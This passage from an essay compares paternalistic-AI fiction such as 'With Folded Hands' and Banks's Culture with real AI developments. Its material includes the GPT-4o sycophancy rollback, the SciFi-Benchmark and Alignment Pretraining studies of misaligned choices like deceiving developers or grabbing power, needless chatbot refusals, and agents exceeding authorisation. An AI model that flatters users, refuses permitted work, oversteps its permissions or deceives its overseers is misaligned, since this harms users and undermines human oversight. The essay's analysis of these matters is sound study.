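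Anthropic's constitution accepts the kinds of reliance on a model that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, in which case the model should just write it, but it should act differently if the person has said they want to improve. This rule is sensible for one conversation but does less to prevent enfeeblement across a whole society, because a million people could each reasonably decide not to learn the same skill. The constitution also gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight, partly in case Anthropic has made mistakes in training, and Anthropic expects to revise the document. Sledge, the inventor in "With Folded Hands," put his machines beyond human control and built them so that no one could change their directive.

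OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, blocks the guardian's reasoning at an earlier step. It tells the model to interpret its rules in light of OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity, but not to act directly to benefit humanity unless someone instructs it to. It also bars the model from appointing itself an enforcer of law or morality. A model that followed these rules could not conclude, as VIKI does, that people's folly gives it the right to govern, though it would depend more on the good sense of whoever instructed it. Neither document shows how the models actually behave.

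These rules again resemble the stories, but the Model Spec mentions fiction mainly as something users want help writing. Anthropic's constitution refers to stories about AI in general terms and tells Claude that it is a new kind of entity that can differ from the AIs in them. Anthropic evidently thinks such stories might affect how Claude sees itself.

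## What is known about the effect of such stories on the public and on language models

Specialists who borrowed from these stories sometimes cited them. Most people who watched *WALL-E* left no record of what they thought of it, so researchers have to infer how caretaker stories affected the public from surveys about AI. Language models are easier to study in one way, because researchers can change a model's training text and then test the result.

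### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted the ideas about AI in them into four pairs. Each pair joins a hope to a fear:

- Immortality and inhumanity: AI might help people live much longer, but they might lose their identity and become more machine than human.
- Ease and obsolescence: machines might free people from work, but then nobody would need those people.
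- Gratification and alienation: machines might satisfy people's desires, but so well that people lose interest in each other.
- Dominance and uprising: machines might give people power over their enemies, and then turn on their owners.

Cave and Dihal think the hopes are unstable, because whatever would fulfil a hope would also make the matching fear possible.

Two of the pairs describe caretaker stories. The pair "ease and obsolescence" fits the humanoids, which clean Aurora's house and put her husband out of business. The pair "gratification and alienation" fits Gunn's sealed cells and Yudkowsky's Mars.

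Neither pair covers paternalism, though. A man who has lost his job to a machine can still mend his kitchen door, but the humanoids won't let Underhill keep a hammer. They also take power, as machines do in the uprising stories, but they do so to protect people, so the scheme has no obvious place for them. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* responds to the scheme with a reading based on gender, which seems most useful for gratification, since many stories about gratification concern what men want from artificial women.

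### What British people said

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of the British public on all eight ideas. The market research company GfK ran it online for the BBC with 1,078 respondents, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the population. The 85 per cent who had heard of AI read eight short statements in random order, without being shown which ones were paired. They said whether they had come across each idea before, scored it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and scored how likely it was to come true. The table gives the results for the two caretaker pairs, with uprising for comparison. Scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned or unlikely, and scores of 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

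| Idea | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

These figures are dated, because the survey came out more than three years before ChatGPT, when few people had held a long conversation with a machine.

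Respondents were at least as concerned about machines that serve people too well as about machines that become more powerful than people. But the obsolescence statement combined the fear that people might rely too much on machines with the fear that machines might replace the need for humans "in jobs, relationships and socialising". Someone afraid of losing a warehouse job and someone afraid of ending up like Forster's Vashti would have given the same answer. Cave and colleagues admit that the wording also overlapped with the alienation statement, so the 51 per cent results for both statements may partly measure the same worry.

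The gratification result is more surprising. The statement described AI as "the perfect friend, there to listen whenever we need". The researchers had meant it to sound wholly positive, but nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited. Cave and colleagues suggest that respondents saw the drawback behind the cheerful wording, as readers of caretaker stories have to do. However, the average score for this statement was 6, slightly on the excited side, which complicates that reading. If both the percentages and the average are right, most of the people in the middle of the scale must have leaned towards excitement.

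A more recent American survey had similar results. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 adults in June 2025, and half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Pew also asked about two losses that the stories describe. It found that 53 per cent expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16 per cent expected it to make them better. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50 per cent and 5 per cent. The two surveys don't show a trend because they covered different countries and asked different questions.

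### Whether the stories caused the fears

A survey of fears can't show that fiction caused them. Cave and colleagues asked whether people had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, a question that doesn't distinguish films from news reports about factory closures. People who already distrust machines may also choose to watch films about untrustworthy ones.

The survey responses suggest that caretaker fiction had little direct influence. Respondents were asked to describe AI to a friend in their own words, and 622 did. A quarter of them mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. The works they named were all films or television series, led by *AI: Artificial Intelligence* with six mentions. One person named *I, Robot*, which has a guardian machine, and nobody named a story by Williamson, Forster or Gunn. This is weak evidence, because people can absorb an idea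 from a film without naming the film later.

More men than women had heard of the immortality, dominance and uprising ideas, and Cave and colleagues suggest that this is because science fiction was long aimed at adolescent boys. They found no significant difference between men and women for ease, obsolescence, gratification or alienation. If their explanation is right, people probably picked up the caretaker ideas outside science fiction, perhaps from news about jobs or from watching their families look at phones. Exposure alone also doesn't fully explain who had heard of the uprising idea. British tabloids often illustrate harmless AI news with pictures of the Terminator, yet respondents with lower incomes and less education were less likely than others to have heard of it, which surprised the researchers.

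An experiment could settle more than a survey, because the researcher decides who reads what. There is good evidence that fiction in general can shift beliefs. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a child in a shopping mall. The readers who became most absorbed in the story held beliefs closer to those it implied, and labelling it fact or fiction made little difference. But the researchers mostly did not control how absorbed readers became, so people who already held such beliefs may have found the story more gripping.

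A 2023 experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues comes closer to AI. Before people talked to a mental health chatbot, the researchers told some that it had caring motives, some that it was manipulative, and others that it had no motives. Those who expected it to care found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. However, the experiment used a short description rather than a story, and it measured opinions of only one chatbot, immediately after the conversation. A test of caretaker fiction would need to randomly assign people to read "With Folded Hands" or an unrelated story of the same length, then ask them a month later whether a household robot should be able to refuse its owner a ladder.

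### How a model judges fictional machines

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which include science fiction and reviews, plot summaries and arguments about it. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues used a language model to list 824 works in which a machine makes an important decision, including 95 nonfiction books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They then had the model recall the key moments in each work, describe the situation and the machine's actions, and generate better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

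The model worked from memory, without the texts, and made mistakes. It said that Skynet, the defence computer in *The Terminator*, attacks humanity to save the planet, but in the film Skynet attacks to save itself. In its account of "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines are at fault for not fully understanding human motives, though in Asimov's story they understand people well enough to protect their pride. For *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, it described someone called Mona secretly changing human psychology, which Lawrence's rules forbid his machine to do. Sermanet and colleagues argue that such errors don't matter much for a test of values, because an invented dilemma is still a dilemma. That is reasonable, but it means the questions are about a model's versions of the stories. The list includes some caretaker stories, such as "The Machine Stops", but not "With Folded Hands" or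 *The Humanoids*.

Three people marked answers to 51 of the questions as desirable or undesirable. The questions came from only six works: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *Superintelligence*, *The Terminator* and *WALL-E*. The researchers then compared those judgments with what the fictional machines had done and with the judgments of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. The main results use the 189 answers on which all three people agreed, which were probably the easier ones. In some runs, the model also received a set of written rules, called a "constitution", and judged whether each answer broke them.

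| Whose judgment | Agreement with the three people |
|---|---|
| The fictional machines' own decisions | 21.2% |
| Random guessing | 52.4% |
| Gemini without rules | 79.4% |
| Gemini told to do what is best for humanity | 91.0% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws and the Zeroth Law | 91.0% |
| Gemini with automatically amended Three Laws | 95.8% |

The fictional machines do badly partly because writers need something to go wrong. The gap between Gemini with and without rules is also less impressive than it looks, because without rules the model had to classify answers as desirable or not, which is a vaguer task than checking whether they break a rule. Rules made a bigger difference when the researchers told the model to swap good and bad. Agreement without rules then fell to 23.3 per cent, while a constitution of 128 heavily amended rules kept it at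 92.3 per cent.

The identical scores in the middle of the table are the most interesting result for caretaker stories. In *Robots and Empire*, following the Zeroth Law leads to everyone on Earth losing their home, and "Do what is best for humanity" is close to what a guardian machine believes it is doing. If neither changes the score, the test is probably poor at detecting guardians. One of the questions suggests why. It puts the model in Skynet's position, about to launch a nuclear strike, and one alternative is to put "minimizing harm and loss of life above all else". All three people approved of that answer, and so did the model. It is plainly better than a nuclear strike, but a humanoid would also have chosen it, and would then have taken away people's needles for the same reason.

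### Judging an answer and acting on it

Agreement on a questionnaire shows that a model can tell which answers people approve of. It doesn't show what the model would do when it has a long task, real tools and no list of options. Similarly, an applicant for a nursing home job can answer interview questions about dignity perfectly and still stop residents from getting out of their chairs. In this test, the model only marked the options it was given as acceptable or not, and didn't have to choose an action.

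Sermanet and colleagues found that misreading instructions was the most common reason for bad decisions in their collection, at 14.8 per cent, according to a model's classification. Gemini rarely misread the paperclip scenario, in which a machine converts everything, including people, into paperclips, so they argue that a machine with broad intelligence would probably have the common sense to avoid doing this. They call this the "Paperclip Paradox". The result counts against stories that depend on a stupid machine. But the genie in "Failed Utopia #4-2" would score very well on the questionnaire, because it tests a machine's understanding, not its goal.

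The researchers acknowledge several of these limits. They say that three raters are too few to represent human values, that the model may recognise the stories, and that a model could behave deceptively outside the test.

### Changing what a model learns about AI

*SciFi-Benchmark* measures a finished model, so it can't show whether stories in the training text helped or harmed it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on different text. Developers usually train a language model first to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then to answer as a helpful assistant (post-training). Tice and colleagues asked whether a model trained on many descriptions of treacherous AI would behave more treacherously when told it was an AI.

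Researchers trained four versions of a small language model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), each on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with unflattering mentions of characters like HAL 9000 from *2001*, and replaced these with more of the remaining text. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in the third version and well in the fourth.

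Tice and colleagues then gave each version thousands of questions, each describing a short scenario with two possible actions, one acceptable and one "misaligned", such as deceiving the model's developers or grabbing power. In one example, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or its own. Another model had written 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents covered the same situations as these questions. They kept back 1,503 questions, written from textbook material, to test whether the effect would spread to situations the documents had not covered.

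| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones, including on the questions kept out of training. The extra bad examples added 6 points on the covered questions and nothing on the others. Because training is expensive, the researchers trained each version only once, so a gap of 6 points could be partly chance. The second row is stronger evidence that frightening descriptions make models worse, since removing discussion of AI lowered the rate by 14 and 18 points. But that removed technical papers and news as well as fiction, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from stories.

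Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time on the covered questions, compared with 9 per cent for the version with good examples. Oddly, the version with extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted through post-training.

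The models were small and much less capable than the best ones, and they answered one question at a time, each with two options. Their post-training was simpler than what large companies use. The study shows that descriptions of AI can change a model's answers, which no one could learn by examining only finished models, but it doesn't establish whether they change how a model acts.

### Fiction and overprotective machines

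The artificial documents in the main experiment included science fiction passages and film summaries along with articles, lectures and research papers, but a smaller experiment looked at fiction separately. Tice and colleagues added kindly AI characters to 5,219 texts of old fiction, so that Huckleberry Finn, for instance, travels with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. They also used 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being represented by a special symbol. Neither collection improved the models' answers nearly as much as the documents about specific dilemmas did.

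The researchers offer several explanations. The documents were much closer to the test questions, while most of a novel describes scenery and other characters. A small model may also fail to connect a loyal friend on a raft with refusing to deceive its developers. The stories about the virtuous being seemed to help when the researchers told the model to act as that being, but they compared it with the model trained on ordinary text. The story models' training text left out most discussion of AI, which lowers the rate by itself. So the experiment shows that these stories taught models less than targeted examples did, but it provides little evidence about whether a frightening novel does any harm.

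Neither *SciFi-Benchmark* nor the experiments by Tice and colleagues test stories about overprotective machines separately, so the effect of such stories is hard to guess. A model might learn from "With Folded Hands" that robots take needles away from people, or it might learn from essays about the story that they shouldn't. The successful documents in *Alignment Pretraining* often show an AI considering a bad action, rejecting it and explaining why. Williamson's humanoids never do this, so the story shows a model the behaviour to avoid but no example of a machine avoiding it.

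Adding more stories about good machines might not help either, because someone has to decide what counts as good behavior. Training a model on documents that praise machines for always keeping people safe could reduce deception and power-seeking but still make the model overprotective. A direct test would compare models trained on documents about overprotective machines with models trained on documents about machines that let competent adults take their own risks. It would also need questions in which protection and freedom conflict, such as whether to book a parachute jump for a healthy pensioner whose daughter disapproves.

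## Where the stories mislead

When Yudkowsky tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they first brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argued that this does harm even if nobody believes the films. A story becomes fictional evidence when people treat it as an observation of what would happen. People who had seen *The Terminator* didn't hide in shelters on the day in August 1997 when its nuclear war was due. But when Yudkowsky asked them to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they objected that this had led to nuclear war in the film, as if the war had happened on another planet.

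Yudkowsky once made the same mistake himself. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has such a connection and doesn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the character was fictional and had never had any hardware.

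The humanoids of "With Folded Hands" exist only in a novelette, but it is easy to treat them as evidence about real robots. Someone who hears about a new robot for old people may object that such robots end up taking everybody's needles away, as though this had happened somewhere.

### Detail and probability

An author has to fill in details that a forecaster could leave open. Yudkowsky parodies a story that keeps the uncertainty, in which the hero creeps into an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent. Few readers would want much of this, so real stories settle on one weapon and one ending. Each choice makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true.

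People often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982, psychologists tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. They asked some of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent. They asked the others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations, and the average was 0.47 per cent. (Both averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of extreme answers.) The second prediction can't be more likely than the first, because whenever it comes true, the first does too. *Burdensome Details*, another essay by Yudkowsky, applies the result to futurists, whose detailed histories of the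 future may persuade people through the same mistake.

The forecasters weren't quite as foolish as this suggests. Each saw only one version of the question, so nobody directly contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may also have reminded people of a way for relations to collapse that the others hadn't considered. If so, the extra detail was useful, and the people who gave the lower figure were wrong because they lacked imagination.

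"With Folded Hands" can be analysed in the same way. Suppose the story requires five things: somebody builds machines that can run a town, their goal puts protection above obedience, a single brain controls them all, nobody can change the goal, and the machines operate on people who object. If each has an even chance once the ones before it have happened, the chance of all five is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. But the general worry about overprotective machines requires only the first two, which together have a 25 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is a mistake to dismiss the worry because the story is far-fetched. If there were ten such stories, each with a 3 per cent chance and no two of which could both come true, there would be a 30 per cent chance that one of them came true.

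### Readers need survivors

Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without anything taking its place. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than a victory over robot warriors but wouldn't be much fun to watch.

Caretaker stories have the same bias, because their plots require living people. Imagine a hundred futures in which people build an extremely powerful machine with the wrong goal. In ninety of them everyone dies at once, in nine the machine keeps people in comfort, and in one a band of rebels defeats it. A publisher who wants living characters can use only the last ten. A reader who took the published stories as a fair sample would think that a misdirected machine keeps people comfortable nine times out of ten, when the true figure is nine in a hundred. These proportions are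 invented too, and nobody knows the real ones, but the publisher's preference would skew the sample whatever they were.

The humanoids' goal is unusually close to a good one, although they can look like the worst possible outcome. A machine would not attend to Aurora's hair unless it cared quite specifically about people.

Williamson's defenders can point out that developers are trying to build machines that help people, so their mistakes should cluster around helpfulness. Near misses may therefore be much more common than they would be if developers chose at random from all possible goals. This is a sensible argument for reading caretaker stories, but it rests on what developers are trying to do, so the number of such stories doesn't strengthen it.

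### A Directive that nobody wrote

Everything the humanoids do follows from the Prime Directive, a nine-word rule that Sledge gave them. Present systems instead learn how to behave from data. According to a description that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI's post-training starts with a broad set of ideal responses and also rewards the model for replies that score well. Developers do write rules for their models, including rules about paternalism, but what a model does depends on what it learned. Readers of these stories may therefore look for a badly worded rule when the problem is in the data.

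OpenAI had trouble of this kind after 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model that most people were then using in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, reinforced their negative emotions and urged them to act on impulse. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) explains that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' "thumbs up" ratings. *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on a forum for AI learners, adds that the update had done well in the company's tests. Expert testers had said that the model "felt slightly off", but OpenAI didn't give their doubts enough weight.

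Counting thumbs up is reasonable, because people mostly like good replies, but it doesn't measure what they will think of the advice a month later. In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also says that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects, which could also summarize Williamson's story.

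The humanoids override a man's wishes for the sake of his safety, while GPT-4o did the opposite and told people what they wanted to hear, at some risk to their safety. Suppose Underhill, still furious with his bank, says he is going to drive there and confront the manager. A humanoid would take his keys. The April version of GPT-4o might have told him that his anger was justified and that he should go at once. GPT-4o was more like the computer in *The Joy Makers*, which also caters to how people feel at the moment. Unlike ChatGPT's users, who could close the window, Gunn's floating citizens can't get out of their cells.

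Needless refusals resemble the humanoids more closely. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program because the question sounds violent. Like the machine that gave almost no weight to Aurora's enjoyment of sewing, it counts the slight risk of helping and ignores what the person loses. But the chatbot withholds only its own help, so its user can find the answer elsewhere, whereas Aurora can't get needles from anyone. And if the chatbot refuses in order to protect other people or its maker's reputation, it isn't being paternalistic.

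In 2025 and 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, also went beyond what their developers had authorised. They generally did so to complete a task rather than to look after anybody, so they resemble the guardian machines only in acting without permission.

Of these failures, only some refusals look much like smothering care. But the idea of a near miss still applies when behavior is trained rather than written, because a count of approving clicks can leave something out just as a sentence can. Sheckley's watchbirds had already got worse by learning, though they started from a written definition of murder. Learned behavior may even be the harder problem. Underhill could read the Prime Directive, but nobody at OpenAI could have found GPT-4o's tendency to flatter people by reading through the model before its release.

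### Perfect on arrival

By the time they reach Underhill's town, the humanoids all mean well, share one goal and make no mistakes. Real AI systems arrive unfinished, from several competing companies. Willison notes that by May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. This is mostly good, because people encounter the faults while the systems are still weak and can compare one system with another. Williamson's readers don't see such a period, so they may conclude that people will face only one decision, when the machines first arrive.

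Williamson can also simply decide that the humanoids sincerely care for people and have no other motive, but sincerity is harder to establish in a real machine. A chatbot that had learned to care about people might write the same comforting reply to a sad message as one that had learned to win their approval, and nobody could tell from the reply which chatbot had written it.

These simplifications have a purpose, though. Williamson leaves out malfunction because readers would otherwise blame it for the harm. His humanoids have already been at work for about half a century when Underhill meets them, so they are a mature product. If there was an early period when they were clumsy and someone might have stopped them, it was on Wing IV, long before Underhill had heard of them.

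### Machines without owners

The Humanoid Institute takes over everyone's property, but nobody gets rich. Asimov's Machines have no shareholders either. ChatGPT belongs to a company, which in April 2025 had 500 million weekly users and an obvious interest in giving them replies they enjoyed. There is no evidence that OpenAI wanted that month's update to make ChatGPT flatter users, and it withdrew the update quickly. Still, understanding what happened requires asking what the company was measuring and what it stood to gain, and these stories give readers little practice at that.

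Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, think the omission suits the people who own real AI companies. They write about Banks's Culture, where benevolent machines called Minds run everything and money no longer exists. Elon Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described and has named some of SpaceX's craft after things in the novels. Jeff Bezos calls Banks a huge personal favourite. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the series the best picture of a future with human-level AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that the Culture's values are a winning strategy. Banks was a socialist who hated the super-rich. Boucher and McAvan argue that his admirers use the distant abundance in his books to excuse the disruption their companies cause now.

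They show convincingly that these men like the books, but have much less evidence that the books changed what anybody did, and they don't claim that fiction determined it. They describe the Culture as a ready-made justification, which someone might pick up after deciding to build AI for other reasons. Some of their interpretation is also a stretch. They infer that Musk sees himself as the mysterious superior intellect in the novel *Excession* because his family office has the same name as the book, but he may just like the word.

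Leaving the owners out makes good artistic sense. Levin put a villain behind UniComp, so readers could blame him. If the humanoids had made somebody rich, many readers would have concluded that a charity or a government department should run them instead. With no owner in the story, readers can see that a charity's humanoids would have banned needles too.

### After the last page

Underhill's story ends with his hands folded, and his situation feels permanent partly because the story stops there. Developers can sometimes correct a real system after releasing it. OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. It then said it would treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to hold back a release and would add an early testing phase.

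Most remedies in real life are partial. A town might let the humanoids drive people home from the pub but not let them ban cars, or give Aurora back her needles and keep the children away from them. People would argue about the details for years and never be entirely satisfied. Such compromises are hard to make into a gripping story, so authors usually end with total defeat or total victory. Campbell's Machine, which leaves, is a partial exception, though its departure is as drastic as the problem it is meant to solve.

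The GPT-4o case offers only limited reassurance. OpenAI could reverse its mistake because it had kept an earlier version and still controlled the new one, which had no way to stop it. Sledge's machines become permanent once nobody can do this. The reversal also depended on someone noticing the flattery. It was crude enough that users complained within days, but OpenAI's own tests had missed it, and a milder version that appeared over a couple of years might have lasted much longer. The stories exaggerate how soon a mistake becomes irreversible, but they are fairly accurate about the cause.

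### Protection as the villain

If the humanoids' ban on driving saved three lives a year in Underhill's town, nobody would ever know whose, not even the people saved, so Williamson couldn't have written a scene about them. He could write one about Aurora because she knows exactly what she has lost. Readers of caretaker stories therefore see much of what people lose to protection but almost none of its benefits.

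The protector is sometimes compared to a mother or a nanny. Williamson agreed with McCaffery that the humanoids might be a mother figure, Goertzel called his proposed guardian a nanny, and opponents of regulation complain about the nanny state. The comparison makes ordinary care, most of it done by women, sound like the first stage of tyranny, even though most children protected by mothers and nannies grow up able to look after themselves.

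A reader who took the humanoids as a portrait of safety rules in general might oppose seat belts, and might also oppose a rule that forbade inventors to switch on powerful machines that nobody could ever alter. Yet the story gives a reason to support the second rule, which would have stopped Sledge. That rule also differs from the Prime Directive because it restricts an inventor to protect other people, which Mill accepted, while the humanoids restrict Aurora for her own protection.

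In Williamson's defence, many institutions have the opposite bias. A council has to answer for a child who breaks an arm on its climbing frame, but nobody has to answer for ten years of dull afternoons if the council removes it. Records of accidents usually leave out the boredom, so a story about it is a useful correction, as long as nobody reads it as the whole account. Williamson's target was also quite narrow. He was writing about protection imposed without weighing benefits against risks, and any sensible seat belt law takes both into account.

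### What one invented case can do

These complaints all concern using the stories as forecasts, but the stories' best defenders use them as counterexamples. People who are hopeful about AI may assume that if a powerful machine has a kind goal and achieves it, people will be well off. A single exception would disprove that general claim, however unlikely the exception is. A story with a 3 per cent chance of coming true would therefore be enough, even though it is a poor forecast. Programmers similarly look for a single strange input that crashes a program, without needing to show that customers will often type it.

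A counterexample must meet the claim's conditions and contradict its conclusion. The machine's goal must be one that the hopeful person would have called kind before hearing how the story ended. The machine must achieve that goal, since otherwise its incompetence could explain the harm. People must end up badly off by a standard the hopeful person accepts. The case must also be possible, and whether fiction can meet that requirement depends on the kind of claim.

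If the claim is that a kind goal logically guarantees a good result, a coherent imaginary case is enough to refute it, just as Nozick's argument didn't require a real experience machine. If the claim is about what could happen in the actual world, the impossible parts of the story matter, and one can test how much by removing them and seeing whether the harm remains. The humanoids depend on rhodomagnetism, which doesn't exist, but if they communicated by radio, one brain could still control a whole planet of them and they would still confiscate the needles. The invented physics therefore affects only how far they can spread. Prime Intellect is a harder case because it couldn't have moved everyone into a world without death unless it had power over matter, and Caroline's misery depends on living there for centuries. If the claim is only that kind machines will usually turn out well, no single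 case, real or imaginary, can refute it.

Aurora is unhappy without her needles because Williamson decided she would be, which doesn't show that real people would feel the same. If people in her position would actually be delighted, the story doesn't refute any conclusion. Readers have to check her reaction against what they know of people, and most will know someone who went downhill after relatives took over the cooking and shopping. A fictional counterexample therefore relies on facts readers already know, but combines them in a way they hadn't considered, much as the mention of Poland may have done for the forecasters in Istanbul.

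The hopeful person can reply that a goal which ignores freedom isn't really kind, so the humanoids never met his conditions. He may well be right, but he has changed his claim. A kind goal now means one that includes everything important, and it is hardly surprising that achieving such a goal would be good for people. He also has to say what the goal includes, which he didn't think was necessary before he read the story.

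### The Culture

Someone who has read many of these stories may conclude that any machine powerful enough to look after everyone must end up stifling them. The usual counterexample from fiction is Iain M. Banks's Culture. Banks warns readers that the Culture doesn't exist, then explains how it works, in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), an essay that his fellow novelist Ken MacLeod posted online for him.

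The Culture has about thirty trillion people, spread across the galaxy. Most live on artificial rings that orbit stars, and many live on ships. The Minds run the rings and ships without needing human help. Banks describes the humans aboard a ship as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". But the Minds use their power very differently from the humanoids in "With Folded Hands".

| Situation | Humanoids | The Culture |
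|---|---|---|
| Someone takes a personal risk | They prevent it | Nothing is compulsory, so the person may go ahead |
| Someone commits murder | They would have prevented it | A drone follows the murderer for life to stop another |
| People are unhappy | They drug them or operate on them | People can release drugs from their own glands at will |
| People disagree with a policy | They carry on | Anyone can call a vote of those affected |
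| Someone wants to leave | They follow | The person may go, on conditions |

In the rows on murder and personal risk, the Minds follow Mill's rule by using force to protect other people but letting adults endanger themselves. The drug glands differ from the worst of Huxley in how the Culture would respond to heavy use. Banks says that if most citizens chose to spend most of their time drugged, the Culture would take this as a sign that something was wrong with their lives. It would try to make reality more appealing, whereas the humanoids would change the citizens.

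The clearest difference is that people can leave the Culture. A citizen who moves to another civilisation loses access to the Culture's technology. Contact, the branch that deals with outsiders, makes sure that he doesn't arrive with too great an advantage over the locals, and it may interfere later if it sees fit. These terms are strict, but they mostly protect his new neighbours. Groups can leave on better terms. When the Culture voted on whether to fight a war against a religious empire called the Idirans, the minority who voted against it declared themselves neutral and split off with their ships and habitats. Millions of those ships were still separate long afterwards. These dissenters kept everything they needed to live well, unlike the workers in Lem's story, who could choose only between starving and becoming discs.

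Critics disagree about whether Banks's Culture solves the problem. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* describes a long scholarly argument about the Culture's politics, including whether they are consistent. Banks had his characters voice some of the objections. Horza, who fights for the Idirans, tells a Culture agent, "You're ruled by your machines." Ziller, a composer living in exile among Culture citizens, notices that people who have abolished every natural danger invent artificial ones because their lives feel hollow.

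In "The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks" (*The New Atlantis*, 2009), the literary critic Alan Jacobs suspects the Minds of a gentler kind of control. He grants that citizens can tell a Mind to stop listening to them and that it appears to comply, at least for a time. But the Minds invented the language that people speak, and they designed it to shape how people think. In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh starts to change when he spends his days speaking a crueller society's language, and the drone accompanying him monitors the change. If the Minds shape what people want, they can safely let them have it. This is a serious objection, though it proves less than it seems to, since parents and schools also teach children a language and values that they didn't choose. The difference is that the Minds know exactly what they are doing and nobody else can check.

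Jacobs also points out that the Minds are much less gentle with outsiders. They secretly encouraged reform in one society with a strict caste system, and the resulting civil war killed billions. This was paternalism towards a whole people, and it failed because the Minds were worse at predicting harm than they thought.

An online post, *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, goes further with a deliberately hostile reading of the books. Its writer notices that the citizens are strangely alike. For instance, none raises an army of clones, though they have the technology. The writer infers that the Minds must be controlling them, probably through their genes. This is the fallacy Yudkowsky described. Perhaps there are no clone armies because Banks wasn't interested in writing about them. The writer rules out such explanations from the start, as a reader may for fun, but an omission from a novel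 isn't evidence that the Minds are hiding something. Several people who replied to the post liked the arrangement anyway. One said that if his life depended on a game of chess against Kasparov, he would rather let a computer choose the moves.

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky objects to the Minds even if they control no one in secret. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who could have beaten the White Witch without the four children. The Culture's citizens justify their easy lives by helping less fortunate civilisations, but a Mind could do that work faster and better. Yudkowsky writes that "the humans need to be needed", and the Minds don't need them. He suggests keeping such machines out of the places where people are trying to make something of their lives. Readers who have been made redundant will probably find this persuasive. But plenty of people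 enjoy playing the violin without being needed as violinists, and the Culture's citizens live for about four centuries, which gives them time to adjust.

The Culture escapes most of what is wrong with the humanoids. Aurora could have her needles there, and Underhill would be free to risk crashing his car. But the Culture does less about the dependence that ruined Forster's people. Its citizens stay healthy and clever, but they rely on the Minds for everything, and their votes take effect only because the Minds carry them out. Banks says that even the most arrogant ship's Mind will at least pretend to listen when its guests ask for something such as more parkland. The Culture also has a weakness as a counterexample, because Banks chose to make the Minds kind, just as Williamson chose to make Aurora unhappy. Banks says that the Minds' designers, who were mostly other machines, gave them a desire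 to live, to understand and to enjoy existence, and he thinks it quite possible that such machines would want to help the civilisation that made them. If they stopped wanting to, the Culture's thirty trillion people could do very little about it.
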